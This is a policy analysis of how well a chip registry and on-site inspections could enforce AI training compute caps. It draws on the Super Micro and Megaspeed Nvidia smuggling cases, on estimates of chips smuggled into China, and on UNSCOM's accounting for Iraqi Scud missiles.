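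Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process and says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025 (The Straits Times, 2026, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*). A month before that statement, the company had said that Megaspeed was "never" its customer (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend*). Both statements could be accurate if the orders were in other companies' names. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the case, reports an allegation that Liaw wanted to put an order for more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company although the real buyer was Megaspeed. A registry entry for that order would have named the Japanese company, and an inspector would have had to visit it to learn that the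 servers weren't there.

### Megaspeed's 136,000 chips

Megaspeed had also bought large numbers of chips through ordinary channels. Epoch AI had concluded in April that Megaspeed and Company-1 were probably different companies and that Megaspeed's suppliers seemed to be Nvidia and the server maker Aivres.

Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia had found at Megaspeed's sites. According to figures Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (the type of processor that includes the H100) between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, leaving about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, uncatalogued. Epoch AI converts these to around 111,000 H100-equivalents, which could exceed a 10^26 cap in 26 days.

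A gap that large is easy to detect. An inspector could draw seven serial numbers at random from the import records and ask to see those chips. The chance that all seven would be among the 86,000 is 0.63^7, or 4%, so the inspector would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. To estimate the missing share to within five percentage points, the inspector would need to check about 360 chips.

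However, the two totals may be from different dates. Chips that arrived after Nvidia's count would appear only in the first total. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg traced a further group of imports to the period after Nvidia stopped supplying the company. At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 per chip, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips. If all of those were among the 136,000 and arrived after the count, they would explain almost half the gap. Some of the rest could have been in transit or in boxes, or Megaspeed could have lawfully sold them to someone outside China. A registry would record the date of every arrival, so officials could compare the count with the entries for the same day.

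The companies' statements don't account for the 50,000. Megaspeed said in November that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures to comply with US export controls. Huang was more specific in an interview on 29 October 2026, saying, "We've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). He may well have been right about the deployments, but counting every chip on a company's sites can't reveal that others are missing. To find missing chips, someone has to start with the import list and look for each chip on it.

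On 1 December, Huang conceded to House investigators under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had believed Megaspeed wasn't responsible for any of the diversion.

### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side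 of the case.

At the Senate hearing, Huang said Nvidia made its decision because Megaspeed was "unwilling" to let Nvidia's compliance staff look inside certain boxes when they visited one of its sites (Forlini 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). He dated the decision to July and said he had learned the reason only that week. An Nvidia spokesperson has described the block as voluntary, because the government had never formally told Nvidia to stop. But the block came just after the government requested records, so Nvidia must have known that officials were interested.

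The refusal was probably the most useful thing anyone learned from these visits. Nvidia didn't need to know what was in the boxes to decide it shouldn't send more. The government took much longer to act on its own suspicions. It didn't add Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions until November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Singapore's police found no offence, although investigations there continue (The Straits Times, 2026, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*).

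### What the formula takes for granted

The sampling formula works only if the inspector picks the chips, can open and test them, and arrives before the owner has time to prepare. The two cases failed to meet these conditions in different ways.

At Megaspeed, the owner kept some boxes out of the sample. A company with 136,000 chips on its books and 86,000 in its buildings can pass any number of checks if it decides which chips inspectors see. The obvious rule is to count a chip as missing if the owner won't show it. Owners sometimes have a good reason to refuse, such as a customer's secret work on the machine, so inspectors could let them postpone a check by a day or two, perhaps with a seal on the server in the meantime.

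The replicas in the Super Micro case broke the second condition. Let d be the chance that an inspector who is shown a fake, or an empty case, recognises it. The formula then becomes

probability of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f × d)^n

If 5% of the chips are missing and inspectors always notice when a chip they check is missing (a detection rate, d, of 100%), 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If d is 10%, it takes about 600. If inspectors look only at the outside of a convincing replica, d is close to zero and a larger sample hardly helps, so it would be better to test a few servers properly than to look at thousands from the outside.

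Inspectors could test a server properly without a monitoring device on the chip. They could switch the server on, read the serial numbers through its software, and give it a calculation that only the declared number of real chips could finish in time. This might take a few minutes for a server already running in a data centre, but a boxed server weighs more than 100 kg and has to be unpacked and connected to a suitable power supply. An inspector might manage only a handful in a day at a warehouse, though that would be enough to find a fake if nearly everything there were fake.

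The third condition is the hardest to meet abroad. Prosecutors say the replicas were in place before the Commerce inspection began, so somebody must have known it was coming. To inspect a foreign warehouse, American officers need the host government's consent and usually the company's cooperation. Getting these takes time and gives people a chance to leak the plan. Officers' authority also stops at national borders. Those who joined the check on Megaspeed in June 2025 had powers in Singapore, but many of its chips were in Malaysia. A treaty could give inspectors a standing right to visit at short notice, and to visit several of an owner's sites on the same day so that no chip was counted twice.

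Random checks of chips listed in the registry also can't find chips that nobody declared, however well inspectors do their work, because those chips have no entry to sample.

### Who would do the inspecting

BIS already carries out end-use checks, which are inspections to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. It reported completing roughly 1,000 to 1,500 a year in the early 2020s. These checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, and some took place before the sale, when the buyer did not yet have any goods to count. In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. Fist and Grunewald found in 2023 that one officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australasia.

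Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026, after the administration had asked for $303 million. The 2026 budget is about a twentieth of what Megaspeed alone spent on Nvidia hardware, and it also has to pay for licensing and every other controlled technology.

If BIS could do 1,500 checks a year, spent all of them on AI chips and looked at one chip per visit, it could complete the sample for a 10^27 cap in about six weeks and the one for 10^26 in about 15 months. The sample for 10^25 would take more than 12 years and the one for 10^24 about 125 years. In practice the work would go faster, because many of the sampled chips would be in the same building. But most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, where BIS doesn't do end-use checks, so a cap would also need domestic inspectors.

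Hiring and training inspectors who can recognise a working server, and getting other governments to admit them, would take longer than finding the money. Fist and Grunewald estimated that a full programme would cost $11 million a year, which is less than 5% of the 2026 budget, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

Sellers also inspect their customers. Nvidia's staff catalogued Megaspeed's servers, and Super Micro's staff audited Company-1. Epoch AI quotes a report that the 2,400-chip order arranged by the grey-market broker William was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia, which wanted to make sure the expensive equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled, so the inspection apparently didn't keep them out of China.

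Sellers have advantages as inspectors. They know what their products look like inside, they have engineers near their customers, and they can refuse the next order without going to court. But they lose money whenever they find a violation. In the Super Micro case, two of the people accused of deceiving the company's auditors were its own managers, one of them a co-founder. The registry could let sellers carry out the visits but choose which serial numbers to check itself, on the day of each visit, and send its own inspectors to repeat some of the checks.

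According to Mollman, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia has also deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. This form of on-chip verification could reduce the number of inspection visits, but it wouldn't help locate chips whose owners don't run it.

### Iraq's Scud missiles

Inspectors have matched a country's weapons with a supplier's delivery records before. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up all missiles with a range of more than 150 km. Most of the ones it had were Scuds from the Soviet Union, which had delivered 819 of them. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which ran the inspections, had to find out what had happened to each one. Its report to the Security Council in January 1999 set out this account:

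| What happened to the missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 |
| Used in tests and development, 1985–90 | 69 |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 |
| Destroyed under UN supervision, July 1991 | 48 |
| Destroyed by Iraq in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 |
| Total | 819 |

The last two rows show how unreliable a first declaration can be. Iraq had 133 of these missiles left after the war and hid 85 of them from the inspectors. In March 1992 it admitted this and said it had already destroyed the 85. UNSCOM inspectors checked the claim by digging up the wreckage. They identified the remains of 83, which brought the number they could account for to 817 of 819.

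That is a very good result, and it took years of inspections with far more intrusive powers than anyone has proposed for a chip registry. The remaining two missiles were 0.24% of the total. The same share of 20 million chips would be about 49,000, enough to exceed a 10^26 cap in about two months. A chip registry as accurate as the Iraq accounts could therefore enforce a cap of 10^27, but not the lower ones.

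UNSCOM's inspectors also had advantages that chip inspectors would lack. A Scud is 11 metres long, Iraq had only one foreign supplier for them, and a destroyed missile leaves a large engine in the ground. But UNSCOM had to rely heavily on Iraqi paperwork for missiles that the army had fired years earlier, whereas a registry that began now could follow new chips from the factory.

The leftover doubt had serious consequences. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that gaps in Iraq's accounting suggested a hidden force of up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. Their estimate covered missiles Iraq might have built as well as imported ones. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons, found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991. The two that UNSCOM couldn't account for were most likely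 destroyed with the others, leaving pieces too damaged or scattered to identify.

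## How many chips escape the records

Nobody has tried to account for each of the world's AI chips, as UNSCOM did for Iraq's missiles. Researchers rely on cases found by prosecutors and journalists to estimate how many chips are already missing, and nearly all of those cases involve smuggling to China.

The most detailed estimate, made by Epoch AI in April 2026, is that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's stock, and comparable to what xAI had at the time. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of the AI computing power in China would be smuggled. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

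### From known cases to a total

Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI makes two separate estimates of the number smuggled, one from evidence of each step.

The first estimate starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips may never have reached China, and most smuggling probably goes unnoticed, so Epoch AI adjusts the total in both directions:

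smuggled chips = alleged diversions × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

None of these numbers is known precisely, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks each number at random from a plausible range, calculates the answer, and repeats this many times to see how much the answers vary.

A calculation with single numbers instead of ranges gives a similar result. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed. Taking the midpoints reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. The simulation's median for this method is 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

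The detection rate affects the estimate most, and it is a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but tax evasion is an imperfect comparison because tax officials receive a return from most taxpayers, while no government receives a yearly list of AI chips.

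Epoch AI also gives two different ranges for the detection rate. Its main text gives 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The footnote probably describes the simulation, since its median matches the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, while the midpoint between 10% and 80% is 28%. The choice affects only the low end of the estimated total. If 153,000 chips were detected, the total is about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 255,000 at 60%. Both ranges start at 10%, which gives a total of 1.5 million.

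More seriously, two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up most of the list. If neither had become public, the list would contain about 30,000 H100-equivalents and the same method would give a total of under 100,000, even though the number of chips in China would be the same. Dividing by a detection rate works much better when there are thousands of similar cases, as there are with tax returns.

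### From the grey market to a total

The second method ignores the individual cases and estimates how much the grey market in China sells:

smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of smuggled chips sold through vendors

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 vendors sold smuggled chips, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 a year. It thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through such vendors, and that buyers arrange their own imports of the rest. If 75 vendors sold 1,600 chips each, near the geometric midpoint of each range, they would sell 120,000 chips, and the total smuggled that year would be about 145,000.

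The largest figure for a vendor's sales is nearly sixty times the smallest, so the estimate depends heavily on a few big sellers that reporters may not have met. For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200 because fewer reports that year gave a count. It also allowed for larger sellers during the months when the US restricted the H20. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

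Epoch AI then combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the one based on known cases. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the market estimate because, according to Epoch AI, both distributions have a long tail of very high values. A very high draw raises the average by more than a very low draw lowers it, so averaging pushes the median up.

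Averaging also narrows the range. If both distributions are lognormal, a 60:40 weighted average reproduces the published median and interval almost exactly. If instead only one method is right and nobody knows which, drawing from one or the other with the same weights gives a range of about 190,000 to 1.9 million. This wider range seems fairer, because averaging assumes the two methods' errors tend to cancel out, even though both methods rely on press reports about the same trade.

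### Why the other estimates are weak confirmation

Two earlier estimates are broadly similar. One is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which also published the 2023 proposal for a registry of exported chips. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated smuggling by shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and by front cloud companies that buy large lots from server makers and pass on some of the chips.

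The other estimate, by ChinaTalk, is a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The table compares the three estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI converted the CNAS estimate.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, based on CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
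| Total | none | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk got its total by adding its own figure for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024. It counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as an H100, but about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s, which are much slower. Correcting for this would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

The CNAS, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimates share data and methods, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI took its vendor numbers for 2024 and most of its sales volumes from CNAS, and says the CNAS model strongly inspired its own market estimate. ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025 is similar to the CNAS one. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both rely on the Super Micro indictment and on the same Financial Times report of $1 billion in smuggled chips. If CNAS misjudged how much a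 typical vendor sells, the error would affect all three estimates.

New cases also change these estimates more than they should. The Super Micro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 chips to 312,000. A model that allowed for undetected smuggling should already have accounted for some large cases coming to light.

More independent evidence comes from CNAS, which searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings that gave stock levels averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But CNAS calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable", and sellers can easily advertise chips they hope to obtain later.

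ChinaTalk also checked its figure for all the computing power available to China, including rented chips. One writer added up every source of supply, while another estimated the total from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. Working separately, they both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This is good evidence for the total but little evidence for the number of smuggled chips, which make up only 16% of it. If the smuggled amount were zero or a million, the total would still be well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

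Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records. This is the most useful check because the figures come from customs offices rather than from reporters or prosecutors. At the average price in the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If most of the gap was AI servers, this one route carried more than half of the 290,000 at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

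### Did Epoch AI count some chips twice?

Two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up 89% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI counted them separately in April, but the December indictment links them. The Korea Times reports that a US attorney said the defendants had diverted servers "on behalf of, among others, Megaspeed and its customers". Some of the chips that seemed to be missing from Megaspeed may therefore also be in the Super Micro total.

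If all of them were, the list would shrink by 111,000, from 282,000 to about 171,000.

Complete overlap seems unlikely, though. The main buyer in the Super Micro case was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON, which received servers worth at least about $2.5 billion, according to Grunewald. The Megaspeed figure covers only chips that Megaspeed imported itself. Servers that the defendants allegedly ordered for Megaspeed in other companies' names probably aren't among those imports, so they couldn't explain why some of the imports are missing.

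The one Megaspeed order with a reported size is also fairly small. Inquisitr describes an alleged plan to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. At eight chips per server, that is about 8,000 chips, or 20,000 H100-equivalents if they were Nvidia B200s. If the list counted all of them twice, removing the duplicates would only lower its total to about 262,000.

It is also unclear whether Megaspeed's chips are missing. Grunewald notes that Nvidia visited more warehouses after its first count and now says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips, without giving a number. However, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*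 (2026). If the census finds every chip, the list's total will fall to 171,000 even if the two cases don't overlap.

Other allegations would raise the total. Grunewald reports that two people who know a former Megaspeed executive say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of those chips Megaspeed had bought. If none were on Epoch AI's list and all were as fast as an H100, the list would grow to about 520,000 chips. Two smaller cases have also become public since April. The Earthmade case involves about 8,500 chips. In the other, prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

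Epoch AI wrote in April that the true total was almost certainly higher than 300,000. That now seems too confident, since the list behind that figure could shrink by more than a third. The effect on the final estimate would be smaller, because Epoch AI had already assumed that only about half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. With the same rough 60:40 weighting as before, removing Megaspeed would lower the combined median from 660,000 to about 560,000. Epoch AI added the smuggling estimates to its ownership data on 30 April 2026, according to the changelog, and does not seem to have revised them since.

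### What the missing chips could train

A single cluster of 660,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation for 90 days would perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, twice the highest proposed cap. It would pass the cap after 44 days. A cluster of 290,000, the low end of Epoch AI's range, would take about 100 days at the same utilisation.

But the chips are not all in one cluster, so the number of owners matters as much as the number of chips. The table shows how many separate clusters the smuggled chips could fill if each cluster were just large enough to exceed a given cap in 90 days.

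| Cap (FLOP) | H100-equivalents per cluster | Clusters from 290,000 | Clusters from 660,000 | Clusters from 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 9 | 20 | 50 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 90 | 206 | 500 |
| 10^24 | 320 | 906 | 2,062 | 5,000 |

The 660,000 chips would have to be spread among more than 2,000 independent owners to keep any one of them from breaking a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, an equal split among three independent owners would be enough.

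Nobody has published a list of who uses the smuggled chips, so the best evidence of who does is the size of known orders. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, which averaged about one server each. Policy analyst Gregory Allen told the House science committee about much larger orders from eight smuggling networks that journalists had investigated in 2024. Each network provided evidence of a completed H100 deal worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 per chip, the price in one of the broker deals on Epoch AI's list, that is at least 2,000 chips per deal. A buyer with 2,000 H100s could break a 10^25 FLOP cap in under five months.

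Epoch AI's list includes larger cases, one involving about 5,600 H100s and another about 10,000. The 10,000-chip case concerns Aperia, a Singapore cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. If one user got all 10,000 chips, that user could exceed a 10^25 cap in a month and a 10^26 cap in about ten months.

The Super Micro case is the only one in which prosecutors describe a large quantity of chips reaching China within a few weeks. The $510 million of servers that allegedly arrived between late April and mid-May 2025 would contain about 29,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the average price in the case. One user could exceed a 10^26 FLOP cap with them in 100 days.

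However, a large smuggling operation doesn't imply that any single buyer has many chips. The servers allegedly went through a network of brokers, who could have sold them to dozens of companies. A patient buyer could also collect chips from many brokers. At least some of the chips end up together in proper data centres. Two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

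Large clusters of smuggled chips are also harder to keep running. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service the chips, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. At a failure rate of 5% a year, a cluster of 320,000 chips would lose about 44 every day, while the owner of 320 would lose one roughly every three weeks and could keep a few spares. The smuggled chips also range from A100s to B200s, and it is awkward to train one model on several generations of chip.

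This evidence makes it very likely that some users of smuggled chips already have enough to break a cap of 10^24 or 10^25. A few could plausibly break 10^26. Nothing public suggests that anyone has gathered the 320,000 chips needed to break 10^27 quickly. That many would be nearly half of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate.

Smuggled chips may be on top of the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced. A smuggled chip often has a recorded owner, such as a company in Thailand or Malaysia, so a researcher working from sales records could count it as traced. A regulator who subtracted declared chips from factory output would find the untraced million but could miss most of the smuggled ones.

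### What smuggling under export controls can prove

US export controls are the closest thing to a test of a chip registry, but they differ from a compute cap in ways that affect how many chips escape the records.

No registry existed during any of these cases. A company that resold a server in Malaysia usually had no duty to tell the American government, so the lack of a report did not distinguish it from a company that had kept its servers. In 2025 CNAS recommended that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Such a rule would have made some of the known schemes much riskier. The 3% is therefore better evidence of what happens without transfer reports than with them.

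We can learn more from the cases about the checks that did exist, such as end-user certificates and site visits. A registry would depend on very similar checks, and smugglers seem to have evaded them for tens of thousands of chips. The people doing these checks were also badly outmatched. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in just three reported cases, more than double the $55 million a year that BIS had to enforce all export controls.

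Because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, smugglers face few problems once the chips cross the border. If China enforced a cap on its own territory, dealers would risk arrest and data centre operators would have to explain their machines to Chinese inspectors. Smuggling would almost certainly fall, but it would also become harder to measure, because half of Epoch AI's method relies on dealers being willing to talk to journalists.

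Demand for smuggled chips was also unusually high, because American controls stopped a whole country's technology industry from buying the chips it wanted, including for ordinary products. Among notable AI models built exclusively in China by 2025, CNAS found 22 whose hardware was known, and only two of those had used Chinese chips. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise in smuggling in 2025 to tighter American rules. Under a cap with a registry, a Chinese cloud company could buy the same chips as long as it declared them. Only customers who wanted to train a forbidden model, or who badly wanted to avoid inspectors, would pay extra for undeclared chips.

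How much demand would fall depends on the cap. A 10^27 cap would have stopped almost nobody in 2025, but a 10^24 cap would forbid training runs of a size that dozens of companies had already done, and some of them might be tempted to continue in secret. A lower cap would therefore probably create a larger black market, and companies would need fewer chips to break the cap.

The smuggling cases also can't show how many chips would go undeclared in the United States, where most of the world's AI chips are. There are no American cases to count because companies there have had no reason to hide chips from their own government, though a cap would give some of them one.

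All these reasons for optimism depend on governments wanting to find the chips. A state that secretly built its own cluster could protect its suppliers from prosecution, keep foreign inspectors away from the site, and pay whatever the chips cost. Smugglers supplying it would have the same advantages they have in China today, and Epoch AI's figures would again be a reasonable guide to how many chips they could deliver.

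A state with its own chip factories might not need to smuggle in undeclared chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had produced about 904,000 H100-equivalents, measured by the chips' rated speeds. If China left a tenth of that output off its register, those roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents could break a 10^26 FLOP cap in 32 days.
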